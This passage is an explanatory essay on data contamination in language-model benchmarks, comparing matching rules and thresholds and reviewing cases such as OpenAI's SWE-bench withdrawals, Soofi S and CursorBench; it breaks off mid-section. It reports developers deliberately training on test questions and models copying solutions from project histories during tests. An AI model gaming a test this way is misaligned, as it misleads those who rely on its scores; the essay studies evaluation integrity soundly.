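# How much contamination makes a benchmark score invalid, and why there is no agreed threshold

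## What a contamination rate counts

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Developers give the questions to a language model and publish the share it answers correctly. MMLU, one of the most widely used benchmarks, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. These questions are a sample, and the score matters mainly because it should predict how well the model would answer similar questions it has never seen.

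That prediction only works if the questions were new to the model. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) gives the example of two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other by having the answer key beforehand. An examiner cannot tell which is which from the marks alone. With language models, outsiders also usually cannot inspect the training data.

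Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close equivalents in a model's training data. Much of it is accidental, because developers collect trillions of words from the web, where benchmarks are also published. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (Sainz, Campos and colleagues, 2023) cites C4, a public training corpus that contained the test questions of several benchmarks because a crawler had copied them from the code-sharing site GitHub. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) notes that blog posts, teaching materials and written-up solutions also carry questions into the data. Questions also enter through the question-and-answer sets that developers use for fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Some developers add test questions deliberately to raise their model's position on a leaderboard.

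Contamination can also happen after release. Sainz and colleagues point out that researchers type test questions into commercial chatbots, whose owners have good reason to retrain on user input. Restricting access to a benchmark offers limited protection. Its questions can still reach a model through aggregated datasets or through distillation, where developers train one model on the output of another (*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, 2026).

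A model trained on a question and its answer may simply recall the answer. The score then reflects "memorization as much as generalization" (*The Benchmark Ceiling*, 2026). It rises, but the model is no more likely to answer an unseen question correctly. Contamination doesn't always raise the score, since a model gains nothing from having seen a question it would have got right anyway.

The obvious precaution is decontamination, which means searching the training data for text that matches test questions and removing it before training. OpenAI tried this for GPT-3, as Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) describe in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They searched for any run of 13 words that also occurred in a benchmark, then cut out the run and a window of 200 characters around it. If this broke a document into more than ten pieces, they discarded the whole document. But a bug left long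 documents such as books unfiltered. Retraining would have cost too much, so they counted the remaining overlap and tried to work out whether it mattered.

### Two thresholds

A contamination rate is the share of a benchmark's questions that a given rule marks as contaminated. If the rule marks 160 of 1,000 questions, the rate is 16%.

People often confuse two different cut-offs. The item threshold is how much of a question must match the training data before the rule marks it as contaminated. The benchmark threshold is the contamination rate above which one would reject the whole score. Both are percentages, and the terms used in the literature add to the confusion. In *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) give every question a contamination score between 0 and 1, then apply a "contamination threshold" to decide which questions count as contaminated.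 This is an item threshold, because it determines which questions are included in the contamination rate but not what to do about that rate.

Most published thresholds apply to individual questions rather than to whole benchmarks. When a developer treats anything under 20% as clean, for example, the 20% is a share of the words in a question. Deciding whether a benchmark score is invalid requires a threshold for the share of contaminated questions in the test, and far less information is available about that.

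### Four matching rules

Later work refers repeatedly to four developers' rules. All four are based on matching text, and three use n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. Tokens are the words and word fragments into which a model's software splits text.

For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues called a question "dirty" if it shared even one n-gram with any training document. They set n for each benchmark according to the length of its shortest questions, with a minimum of 8 words (except for word puzzles) and a maximum of 13. They made the rule strict so they could be confident that the remaining questions were clean, and they accepted that it would raise false alarms. It marked more than 90% of the questions in QuAC, SQuAD 2.0 and DROP as dirty. These benchmarks supply a passage and ask about it, and when Brown and colleagues inspected the matches by hand, they found the passages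 in the training data but never the questions and answers.

Google's 2022 rule for PaLM requires much more overlap. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) and Li, Guerin and Lin's *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) both say it counts a question as contaminated if 70% of its 8-grams occur somewhere in the training data, so one shared phrase is no longer enough. This was partly because of the false alarm just described, since some benchmarks copy their passages word for word from the web even though the question and answer never appeared there.

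OpenAI then changed its method. For GPT-4, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it removed spaces and symbols from both the questions and the training text, took three random 50-character strings from each question, and marked the question as contaminated if any of them appeared in the training data. If a question was shorter than 50 characters, it used the whole question. OpenAI acknowledged that this method can miss a real match when the wording differs slightly, and that it could also mark a question whose answer the model had never seen, because the search ignored the answers.

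Under Meta's rule for Llama 2, a token counts as contaminated if it belongs to a run of more than 10 tokens that appears in both the question and the training data. The two versions of the run may differ in up to four places, though not in the first ten tokens or at the very end. A question's contamination percentage is the share of its tokens in such runs. Meta called questions under 20% "clean" and those at 80% or above "dirty". It also repeated the analysis with minimum run lengths of 20, 30, 40 and 50 tokens, because short fragments from many unrelated pages can add up to a high percentage even when no page contains the question.

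### One question under four rules

Suppose a question is 40 words long, and its only overlap with the training data is a run of 13 words that appears on one web page. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume every word is one token and five letters long.

GPT-3's rule marks the question. One shared run is all it needs, and 13 words is long enough for any n the rule allows.

PaLM's rule would not mark a 40-word question that shares a single 13-word run with the training data, because it requires at least 70% of the question's 8-grams to appear there. The question contains 33 8-grams, one starting at each of the first 33 words, and the run contains 6 of them, or 18%. A single run would have to cover 31 of the 40 words for the rule to mark the question.

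Under Llama 2's rule, with the shortest minimum run, 13 of the question's 40 tokens match. That is 33%, which puts the question in the middle band, neither clean nor dirty. With a minimum of 20 tokens, the match no longer counts, so the question is 0% contaminated and clean.

Under GPT-4's rule, whether the question counts as contaminated depends on chance. The question is 200 characters long without spaces, so it contains 151 possible 50-character strings, of which only 16 lie wholly inside the matching run. The chance that at least one of three random draws picks one of those 16 is about 29%, so two correct runs of the same check could easily give different results.

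Contamination rates for real benchmarks show the same spread. The table gives published rates for MMLU, including one from *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a search tool for very large text collections.

| Source | Text searched | What marks a question | Share of MMLU marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GPT-4 Technical Report* | GPT-4's pre-training data | one of three 50-character strings found | about 0.6% |
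| *Llama 2* | Llama 2's training data | 80% or more of tokens in long matched runs | 11% |
| *Llama 2* | Llama 2's training data | 20% or more of tokens in long matched runs | 16% |
| *Infini-gram mini* | DCLM-baseline, a public web corpus | a "dirty" label from string matching | 27.7% |
| Li and colleagues | Common Crawl, a public web archive | a word-overlap score above 0.75 | 29.1% |

These figures are not strictly comparable because the searches covered different text and OpenAI estimated its figure from 1,000 randomly chosen questions. The rules alone therefore cannot explain the whole gap between 0.6% and 29.1%.

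Llama 2's results on HellaSwag make a cleaner comparison because the model, the training data and the matching method all stay the same. HellaSwag is a benchmark that asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description. With the item threshold at 20%, Meta's rule marks 2,651 of the 10,042 questions as contaminated, a rate of 26%. At 80%, it marks 848, or 8%. Someone who rejects any score with a contamination rate above 10% would therefore reject the HellaSwag result at the 20% item threshold but accept it at 80%. A benchmark threshold means very little unless the item threshold is stated too.

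Rates also depend on which part of a test item has to match. Of the 4,077 MMLU questions that Li and colleagues marked as contaminated, 678 were found without their answers. Requiring the answer as well lowers the MMLU rate from 29.1% to 24.3%. The same requirement would presumably have removed most of the matches counted in GPT-3's reading benchmarks.

### No agreed level

Li and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there was "no consensus yet on best methodologies and acceptable contamination levels". Sainz and colleagues also wrote that year that there was no consensus on the best methodologies. As a fallback, they proposed using the contamination rate, which is the percentage of a benchmark that can be found in the pre-training data.

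Nothing published since seems to have settled either half. The closest statement from 2026 is by Angulo and colleagues, who write "We set no universal threshold", but they mean this only for one special form of contamination, where the questions are new but follow a pattern that was very common in training. They want evaluators to alter such questions (new names, new numbers) and report how much the score changes.

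Researchers keep introducing new rules for deciding when a test item is contaminated. For *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), a small model trained on a single graphics processor, the developers rejected a training example if it shared a 13-gram with a test question and at least 60% of the tokens also matched in the same order. This removed 23 examples, though they noted that the check did not prove there was no contamination. *IronLLM* (2026) matches runs of only 5 words, gives more weight to the rarer ones, and also searches the fine-tuning data by meaning to catch reworded test questions.

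A more basic obstacle is that most readers never see a rate. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders examine the first capability score in each of 38 documents, including developers' reports on their own models, benchmark papers and third-party evaluations. Only 5% fully reported what anyone had done about test questions in the training data, and 21% mentioned it at all, so even an agreed threshold could not have been applied to the other 79%.

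People have taken five main positions on what to do with scores from contaminated benchmarks. Some hold that any known exposure disqualifies a score, which amounts to a threshold of zero. Others would set a maximum contamination rate and reject scores from benchmarks that exceed it. Many developers keep the score but also publish one for the clean subset, which is the questions not flagged as contaminated. A fourth group thinks no single threshold suits every benchmark and would judge each dataset by how much contamination measurably changed the result. Others would stop using the rate and test the model on new questions.

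## The view that any known exposure disqualifies a score

On the strictest view, the threshold for contamination should be zero. If anyone finds a benchmark's test questions in a model's training data, the model's score on that benchmark is invalid, even if there were only a few questions and they seem to have made little difference.

The argument starts from the premise that test questions must be new to the model. Sainz and colleagues describe this as the normal standard in language research, where test data had to be "totally unseen during development". They consider an experiment "completely invalidated" if the training data included the answers to the test questions. They are more lenient about the practice questions that many benchmarks publish alongside the test. A model that trained on those can still be compared with others that did the same, but its developer can't claim it did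 the task with few or no examples.

Exposure is also hard to undo. A developer who finds test questions in the data after training can't simply remove them from the model, and retraining is expensive, which is why OpenAI didn't retrain GPT-3. A clean result may not last, either. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, points out that every detection method finds only past contamination, and that a benchmark certified clean may appear in a later web crawl.

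A small measured effect doesn't establish that a score is valid either. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) describes an audit of public brain-scan datasets in which models were scored before and after the removal of test images that duplicated training images. The paper calls an unchanged score "the dangerous one" of the two possible outcomes, because people routinely take it as proof that the benchmark was sound. The models were image classifiers, but the same mistake is easy to make with text.

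Developers could also abuse any limit above zero by deliberately training on as many test questions as it allows. If the limit were 10% on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, a developer could train on 100 of them. If the model would have got 60 of those right anyway, memorizing all 100 would add 40 correct answers, or 4 percentage points, to its score. If the developer chose 100 questions that the model gets wrong, the gain would be 10 points. Outsiders couldn't distinguish this from accidental contamination.

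### The proposal to flag papers

Sainz and colleagues worried more about contamination's effect on research than on leaderboards. A researcher who tests a hypothesis with a contaminated model may publish a wrong conclusion and lead others to discard a correct one. Their example was CoNLL-2003, a benchmark for finding names in text. They presented evidence that ChatGPT, GPT-3 and the coding model Codex had been exposed to it, and pointed to several preprints and at least one conference paper that had evaluated these models on it.

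They wanted reviewers to check for contamination before publication, and conferences to find a way to flag papers when it is discovered later. Each flag would come with the evidence and an explanation of how the contamination affects the paper's conclusions. A zero threshold doesn't require that explanation, because exposure alone is enough to throw out the score.

They also called for a public registry of known cases, and this part went ahead. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz and 27 co-authors, 2024) compiled 566 entries from 23 contributors, covering 91 contaminated sources. Researchers can consult the registry to avoid reporting results on data known to be contaminated. It can't help with models whose training data nobody outside the company has seen, unless someone gets the model to reproduce the test.

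Some developers had already applied the strict rule to their own models. Sainz and colleagues note that OpenAI didn't evaluate GPT-4 on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, because it found that parts of the benchmark had got into GPT-4's training data.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

In a much more prominent withdrawal, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores on February 23, 2026, and recommended that other developers stop too.

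SWE-bench, which dates from 2023, gives a model a description of a bug or a requested change from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code from before the programmers dealt with it. The model must change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of these problems. OpenAI published it in August 2024 after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems and removed those with unfair tests or vague descriptions. It became a standard score in announcements of new models.

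OpenAI said in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it abandoned the benchmark because many of the tests were still faulty and models had trained on the solutions.

The first reason came from an audit of 138 problems that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had failed to solve consistently over 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one problem's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

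The 59.4% figure covers only the problems OpenAI picked and can't be extended to the whole benchmark. OpenAI picked them because a strong model kept failing them, and unfair tests are one reason a strong model fails. The 82 faulty problems make up about 16% of the 500, which is still a lot for a benchmark on which the best models were already scoring 80.9%. If no honest solution could pass any of the 82, the highest honest score would be about 84%.

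The two faults also make each other worse. A model trained on the original fix can reproduce the function name the tests expect, so it can pass where a better programmer would fail. OpenAI first suspected this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a statement that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

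Those 31 problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, and the best published score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months. About 30 remembered fixes would be enough to produce a rise of that size. OpenAI didn't report how many of the 31 depended on recall, so one can't conclude that contamination explains the whole rise.

The Django case is also a problem for a rule based on exposure. OpenAI traced GPT-5.2's information to the release notes, which are ordinary documentation that a good coding model ought to have learned. They revealed the answer only because the problem was badly specified.

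### Getting models to recite the fixes

To find out how widespread the exposure was, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three other models: its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For every problem in the benchmark, GPT-5 received the description, the tests and the reference fix, which is the change the human programmers had made. It then had 15 turns to elicit what the other model had memorized, adjusting its approach as it went. A judge model graded each reply for signs of contamination, from "none" to "strong". A second judge checked the strong cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much, and staff reviewed the published examples by hand.

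All three models could reproduce the reference fix or specific wording from the description for at least some problems. Gemini was given only a problem's ID and produced details of the description and the exact pattern the fix had introduced for checking usernames. Claude recalled a four-line change, the file and function it was in, and a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5.2 was given a fragment of a description and returned the condition the fix had added to Django's login code. OpenAI calls this "the exact gold patch", though the model put the condition a few lines earlier than the programmers had.

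This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the problems, but weaker evidence about their scores. An interrogator with the answer key and 15 attempts may get a model to recall more than it would while fixing a bug normally. OpenAI said it had also found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but it didn't say how much more likely.

It also didn't publish a contamination rate, although it had probed every problem and graded the replies. It said the models had seen "at least some of the problems and solutions", but didn't say what rate would have been acceptable. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, complains that it didn't release its verdicts on individual problems either, so nobody else can work out the rate or recalculate scores with the affected problems removed.

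This makes the withdrawal look like an application of the zero threshold, and OpenAI's comparison with students who see an exam in advance points the same way. Its next recommendation doesn't fit. It advised developers to use SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark of the same kind, even though the same probing had found some contamination there too. The cases were "significantly rarer and less egregious", and no model had recited a complete fix. Under a zero threshold, SWE-bench Pro would have been out as well. OpenAI was evidently willing to accept some exposure, but it never wrote down how much. Two months later, according to Ganhotra, it published a SWE-bench Pro score for GPT-5.5 with an asterisk about evidence of memorisation. (Anthropic, which had found similar signs in its own checks, also kept reporting its SWE-bench scores.)

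OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 because of broken problems, not contamination. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public problems were broken. An automated pipeline with a final human check found 27.4%, and a separate review by software engineers found 34.1%. The faults were overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading descriptions, and tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the full set, estimated that 15–24% of the problems were unsolvable.

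Contamination may still have contributed to the scores. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is hard to explain if 30% of the problems are broken. Lax tests account for some of this because they accept bad solutions. But when a test requires something the description omits, a model has to guess it, recall it from training or, in some cases, copy a solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because models were copying solutions from the projects' stored histories during the test.

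The two withdrawals support the strict view less than they seem to, because broken tests were half the case against SWE-bench Verified and all of the stated case against SWE-bench Pro.

### Two responses from July 2026

Soofi S, an open model built by a consortium of German research institutes and companies, is a clearer example. The developers had included a dataset of reworded practice questions from 25 benchmarks to familiarise the model with the format of these tests. Shortly after the release, outsiders found that the published data also contained reworded questions, in English and machine-translated German, from the test set of GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions.

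GPQA got into the dataset because the developers' software selected data by label. GPQA has no practice questions, and the hosting site Hugging Face gives its only set of questions the default label "train". When the developers went back through the dataset, they found three other benchmarks that had got in the same way, but they had not used any of these to evaluate the model.

*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) removed GPQA from every table and chart and recalculated the averages without it for all the models compared. The developers didn't try to estimate how many points the exposure had added, and it isn't obvious how they could have done so from their records. During the last phase of training, the score on the hardest part of GPQA rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4, with no jump when the contaminated data was introduced. Scores on unaffected benchmarks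 rose by similar amounts, including 9 points on the science and mathematics part of MMLU and 18.3 on a coding test. The developers concluded that the inflation looked just like real improvement.

This case illustrates the strict view well. The developers knew about the exposure, couldn't tell how it had affected the score, and dropped the score. That was easier because they had about 30 other benchmarks to report, and The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) notes that the model's ranking didn't change. They did give up a 9.6-point lead on GPQA over the Nvidia model whose design they had copied.

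They also promised to screen future training data for n-grams that overlap with their tests. That probably wouldn't have caught this leak, because reworded questions get past n-gram filters, according to Angulo and colleagues. More usefully, the developers now check each dataset against its original publication instead of trusting the label.

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had a similar problem in the same month with Grok 4.5, a model it trained with SpaceXAI. Cursor has its own benchmark, CursorBench, whose tasks come from real sessions with the tool, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. An earlier copy of Cursor's own code had accidentally gone into the model's training data. Cursor left CursorBench out of the results in *Introducing Grok 4.5* for that reason, acknowledging in a footnote that the model had an advantage and that "the exact impact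 is unclear".

Cursor didn't stick to that strict response. Its public CursorBench leaderboard listed Grok 4.5 at 66.7%, with an asterisk and much the same footnote. The score tied with that of Claude Opus 5 at its "high" setting, though Grok 4.5 cost $1.51 per task and Claude Opus 5 cost $3.91. A customer comparing the two would want to know whether Grok 4.5 would have tied without the exposure. If the exposure added just 2 points, removing them would put Grok 4.5 behind three entries from other developers that scored lower on the leaderboard. The footnote gives customers a reason to discount the score but no estimate of how much. Cursor later replaced the tasks, and Grok 4.5 doesn't appear on the new leaderboard.

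Still, Cursor did disclose the problem, which points to a weakness in the strict rule. It disqualifies scores only for *known* exposure, so a developer can comply by not checking its data for test questions. Soofi S lost its GPQA score because its developers had published their data for anyone to search. A company that kept its data secret and never checked it would have kept the score. A zero threshold would work better if developers also had to show that they had checked.

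### What would be left

The main objection is that this view would disqualify scores on almost every public benchmark. *The Benchmark Ceiling* calls contamination pervasive, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of how well benchmarks measure what they are meant to, considers it likely even when developers act in good faith. Sainz and colleagues concede that avoiding contamination completely "is not realistic", because a developer can't know every test that researchers will later use. They also considered giving up all datasets with published test answers, but accepted that this would severely reduce the number of tasks that have a benchmark. For these reasons, they also proposed a registry and flags.

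Defenders of the rule can reply that other tests exist. *FictionalQA* (2025) mentions benchmarks whose questions are constantly replaced, and others whose owners keep the questions on a private server and run the models themselves. OpenAI pointed to its GDPval benchmark, for which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers, though it admitted this takes a lot of resources. The Soofi consortium had one of its members check the model on deliberately withheld questions. If such tests are available, losing the public ones matters less, although Angulo and colleagues argue that keeping a test private closes only one of five routes by which answers can reach a model.

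A second complaint is that the rule ignores the size of the error, and replacement tests don't fix this. OpenAI's search marked about 0.6% of MMLU as contaminated for GPT-4. Even if GPT-4 would have got all of those questions wrong without seeing them first, they could have added at most 0.6 points to its score. The search may well have missed some contaminated questions, so someone who distrusts it has a reason to distrust the score. But someone who accepts the 0.6% figure and still rejects the score is rejecting a result that is accurate to within a point. A zero threshold also requires a definition of exposure. Under GPT-3's matching rule, a single shared run of 13 words would disqualify a whole benchmark.

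## The case for a fixed percentage

A fixed cut-off is a compromise. Developers and researchers would agree on a maximum contamination rate, say 2%, then accept scores at or below it and reject the rest. A trace of contamination would no longer invalidate a benchmark, but a developer couldn't excuse heavy contamination by disclosing it in a footnote.

The main advantage of a fixed percentage is that people would choose it before seeing any results. With one in place, OpenAI would have had to state a contamination rate for SWE-bench Pro, and Cursor one for CursorBench, and compare it with a limit they hadn't picked. Scientists do much the same when they fix the significance level of a statistical test in advance, usually at 5%. That level is arbitrary, but it is harder to adjust to suit the results than a judgement made afterwards. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) took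 this approach to contamination tests, fixing its procedure, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, before computing the outcomes.

A cut-off is also easy to apply. A developer searches the training data once, counts the matching questions and divides by the total number of questions. Measuring how contamination affected the score can take far more work. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) repeated a training run of 100 billion tokens on uncleaned data to measure this effect. But the search is easy only for someone who has the training data. Angulo and colleagues point out that this kind of contamination is specific to a training run, so nobody can certify a benchmark as clean on the day of its release, and the developer who publishes the score is the one who can disclose the contamination.

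A low limit would also cap the gains from deliberate cheating. At 2%, a developer could add at most 2 points.

### The 2% rule in Tülu 3

The clearest working example comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its models together with their training data. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes how the institute's team used two thresholds to keep test questions out of the fine-tuning data for its Tülu 3 models.

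The item threshold is 50%. A question has "significant overlap" with a training example if more than half of its tokens match that example, and a token matches if it lies in an 8-gram that the two share. The 40-word question discussed earlier, which shares one run of 13 words with a web page, would reach only 33%, and it would need a run of 21 words to count. Because all the matches must come from one example, scattered phrases from many documents can't combine to cause a false alarm, as they could under Meta's Llama 2 rule.

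Under the other threshold, the team considered a training set contaminated if its examples overlapped with more than 2% of the questions in any benchmark the team used. It removed every training set that failed this check against its "unseen" evaluations, which it had held back during development.

The 2% is a share of the benchmark, not of the training data, and the two shares can differ greatly. *FLUX* (2026) searched about 62 million documents for benchmark text and found 117 that overlapped with MMLU, roughly 0.0002% of the corpus. Those 117 documents contaminated 322 MMLU questions, or about 2.3% of the benchmark, which would be enough to exceed a 2% limit (although *FLUX* used different matching software).

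The Tülu 3 team compared only the prompts, because developers often use language models to write new answers to old questions. A match therefore shows that the question was in the training data, but the right answer may not have been. The search also caught mathematics problems that differed from test problems only in their numbers.

The 2% figure doesn't seem to have been special even within the project. A list of contaminated public datasets in the same paper uses 5% as its cutoff for significant overlap.

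### What the Olmo 3 team does now

Olmo 3 is a later family of models from the same institute. For its fine-tuning data, Ettinger and colleagues followed the Tülu 3 settings, with 8-grams and an item threshold of 50%, but they measured the 50% as a share of the question's 8-grams instead of its tokens. In a 40-token question, a single matching run would therefore have to be 24 tokens long to exceed the threshold, instead of 21. They also ignored matches on stock phrases and on strings made up mostly of single-character tokens, which are common in mathematics.

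They don't mention the 2% when describing this step. They removed the matching portions of the data whether or not the training set as a whole exceeded a limit.

For the earlier stages of training, they built a separate tool called decon. It samples n-grams from a training document and looks them up in an index of test questions. When one matches, it extends the match in both directions until 11 n-grams have failed to match that question. It then scores the match, giving rare n-grams more weight. If the test item has a question, an answer and a passage, their weights start at 70%, 20% and 10%. Short items need a closer match. The tool removes any document that scores above a threshold, which the team tuned by reading examples. It also has no allowance for a benchmark as a whole.

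The institute that produced the 2% rule now seems to remove everything its software flags. Other developers have also adopted the item threshold. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), on a model for computer security, uses 8-grams and a 50% threshold, adds a search by meaning, and reports the percentage of each benchmark that it flagged.

Olmo 3's developers aimed to remove every match with test questions from its training data, but a large leak remained. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, word for word in the data for reinforcement learning, a late stage of training. The Olmo team has since fixed this. A final count of exposed questions should have caught the error even with a limit of 10% or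 20%, so a cut-off can help developers who are aiming for zero contamination to notice mistakes. A cut-off would be much less useful against reworded questions. When Spiesberger and colleagues ran the Olmo 3 decontamination pipeline on reworded or equivalent versions of test problems, it removed fewer than 6% of them.

### From cleaning data to rejecting scores

The Tülu 3 rule is for choosing training data, not for invalidating benchmark scores. If a training set fails, the developer leaves it out and publishes the score as usual. Using the same 2% threshold to reject scores after training would require several changes to the rule.

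A fixed limit would have to apply to all the training data together. Suppose the limit is 2%, and a developer uses ten training sets that each overlap with a different 1.5% of a benchmark. Each set would pass, but together they would expose the model to 15% of the questions. A developer could also get a failing training set to pass by splitting it into ten files. To judge a score, evaluators would have to count each exposed question once across everything the model trained on, including its original web data.

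The effect of a fixed percentage also depends on the size of the benchmark. *Infini-gram mini* reports that string matching against a January 2025 web crawl flagged 0.89% of GPQA and 10% of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. If a model had trained on that crawl, its GPQA score would be valid under a 2% limit and its AIME score would not. But AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so 10% is three questions and a single question is 3.3%. A 2% limit allows no contaminated questions on any test with fewer than 50.

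Everyone would also have to use the same matching rule, because the contamination rate depends heavily on it. That may be hard to arrange. According to *DataComp-LM* (2024), which describes a public training corpus, "a generally applicable decontamination rule is difficult to specify" because benchmarks come in many formats and people disagree about what contamination is.

False alarms alone can also push a benchmark over a low limit. When the training data is secret, outsiders sometimes show a model the first part of a question and check whether it can produce the rest. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) recommends showing at most 60% of the question and leaving at least 15 words to complete. When researchers showed 80%, even a test that required an exact match flagged 8.6% of the questions that should have come out clean. At that rate, an uncontaminated benchmark would, on average, exceed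 a 2% limit. The sample was small (60 problems), but the false-alarm rate would have to be several times lower for a 2% limit to be usable.

### What a principled cut-off needs

Even a perfectly measured rate doesn't tell you how wrong the score is. For that you also need the exposure gain, which is the model's accuracy on the contaminated questions minus the accuracy it would have had on them unseen. The two multiply to give the inflation, the number of points that contamination adds to the whole score:

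inflation = contamination rate × exposure gain

Suppose 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions are contaminated. The model would have got 40 of those 100 right without exposure, but it gets all 100 right after seeing them. The exposure gain is therefore 60 percentage points on the contaminated questions. The 60 extra correct answers raise the model's overall score by 6 points, which is 10% of the exposure gain.

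To turn this into a cut-off, you have to decide on a tolerable error. This is the largest inflation that would leave the conclusion drawn from the score unchanged. If *r* is the contamination rate and *g* the exposure gain, the highest acceptable rate is:

*r*\* = tolerable error / *g*

With a tolerable error of one point, the answer varies enormously.

| Exposure gain | Highest acceptable contamination rate |
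|---|---|
| 60 points | 1.7% |
| 10 points | 10% |
| 2 points | 50% |

Real gains vary at least this much. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025), intensive deliberate contamination raised accuracy by 1.9 to 78.7 points, which would put the limit anywhere from 53% down to 1.3%. Ettinger and colleagues found all of GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, in their uncleaned data, but the model trained on that data scored slightly lower on the benchmark than the one trained on clean data, so that result would give no limit at all.

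The tolerable error also depends on how the score is used. A one-point error can change which of two close models ranks first, but it may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether a model is roughly competent.

### The ceiling effect

Exposure gain varies partly because no model can score above 100%. A model that would get 94% of the questions right unseen can gain at most 6 points on an average question, while one that would get 40% right can gain up to 60. If both models gain the maximum, keeping the error in the overall score within one point limits contamination to about 17% of the questions for the stronger model and 1.7% for the weaker one.

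The same contamination rate can inflate two models' scores by different amounts, so a single percentage doesn't treat all models equally. Suppose two models have each seen 10% of the benchmark and memorized that portion. The weaker one goes from 40% to 46%, and the stronger one from 94% to 94.6%. The error is ten times larger for the weaker model, and the gap between them shrinks from 54 points to 48.6.

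A reader who sees only the published score, which already includes any inflation, can estimate the worst case by assuming that the model got every contaminated question right and that those questions were as hard as the others. If 15% of the questions are contaminated and the published score is 94%, the model must have got about 93% of the remaining questions right, so the inflation is about 1 point. If the published score is 50%, it must have got only about 41% of the remaining questions right, so the inflation is nearly 9 points. A 15% contamination rate may be tolerable in the first case but is hard to defend in the second.

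The assumption about difficulty matters, though. If the contaminated questions are exactly the ones the model would have missed, each one adds a full correct answer, even for a model that would score 94%, so the exposure gain can be as high as 100 points. A cautious evaluator who knows nothing about the gain would have to assume 100 points. The formula then gives a contamination limit equal to the tolerable error, so a tolerance of one point allows 1% contamination. This is the best argument for a low fixed percentage, because the evaluator doesn't have to estimate how much the model memorized.

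Even that guarantee can fail, because the formula holds only if seeing some questions doesn't help a model answer the others. Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and its accuracy rose by about 20 points on each half. With a contamination rate of 50% and a gain of 20 points, the formula gives an inflation of 10 points, but the whole score rose by about 20.

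Anyone who adopts a single percentage has therefore also chosen a tolerable error and an exposure gain without stating them. A 2% limit is right for a tolerable error of one point if the exposure gain is 50 points, for an error of 0.2 points if the gain is 10, and for an error of 2 points if the gain is 100. If one point is tolerable and the gain is only 2, a 2% limit rejects scores that are off by a twentieth of a point. These choices would be easier to debate if the people proposing a limit stated them.

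### Cut-offs on the error itself

One recent proposal sets a threshold for the error in the score rather than for the contamination rate. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compare a model's accuracy on the original questions with its accuracy on paraphrases, after correcting for any change in difficulty. They flag a model if the gap is statistically significant and larger than 5 points.

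They tested this on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. It flagged neither of the two models trained only on legitimate practice questions, and it flagged 62% of those trained once on the test questions. It missed the rest partly because the average gap in that group was only 6.2 points, close to the 5-point cut-off. A 5-point limit also allows errors large enough to matter in a close comparison, so it needs as much justification as a 2% contamination rate does.

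Xiao and Cheng also looked for the point at which contamination changes a ranking. In a simulation based on 47 public models, they gave half the models an advantage on half the questions. The ranking changed meaningfully only when that advantage reached about 16 points, which by the formula above adds 8 points to the score. But they measured the change by the correlation between the old and new rankings, which can barely move when two neighbouring models swap places. An 8-point limit might therefore protect the general order of a leaderboard, but it would be far too loose for a customer choosing between the top two models.

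## Reporting the score on clean questions as well

Any cut-off, whether on the contamination rate or on the error, requires someone to decide how much is too much. Many developers have avoided that decision by publishing two scores, one for the whole benchmark and one for the clean subset. No one then has to declare a score invalid. A reader who sees 82% on the whole benchmark and 79% on the clean subset can decide whether the three-point difference matters for their purpose.

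The procedure is cheap for anyone who has the training data:

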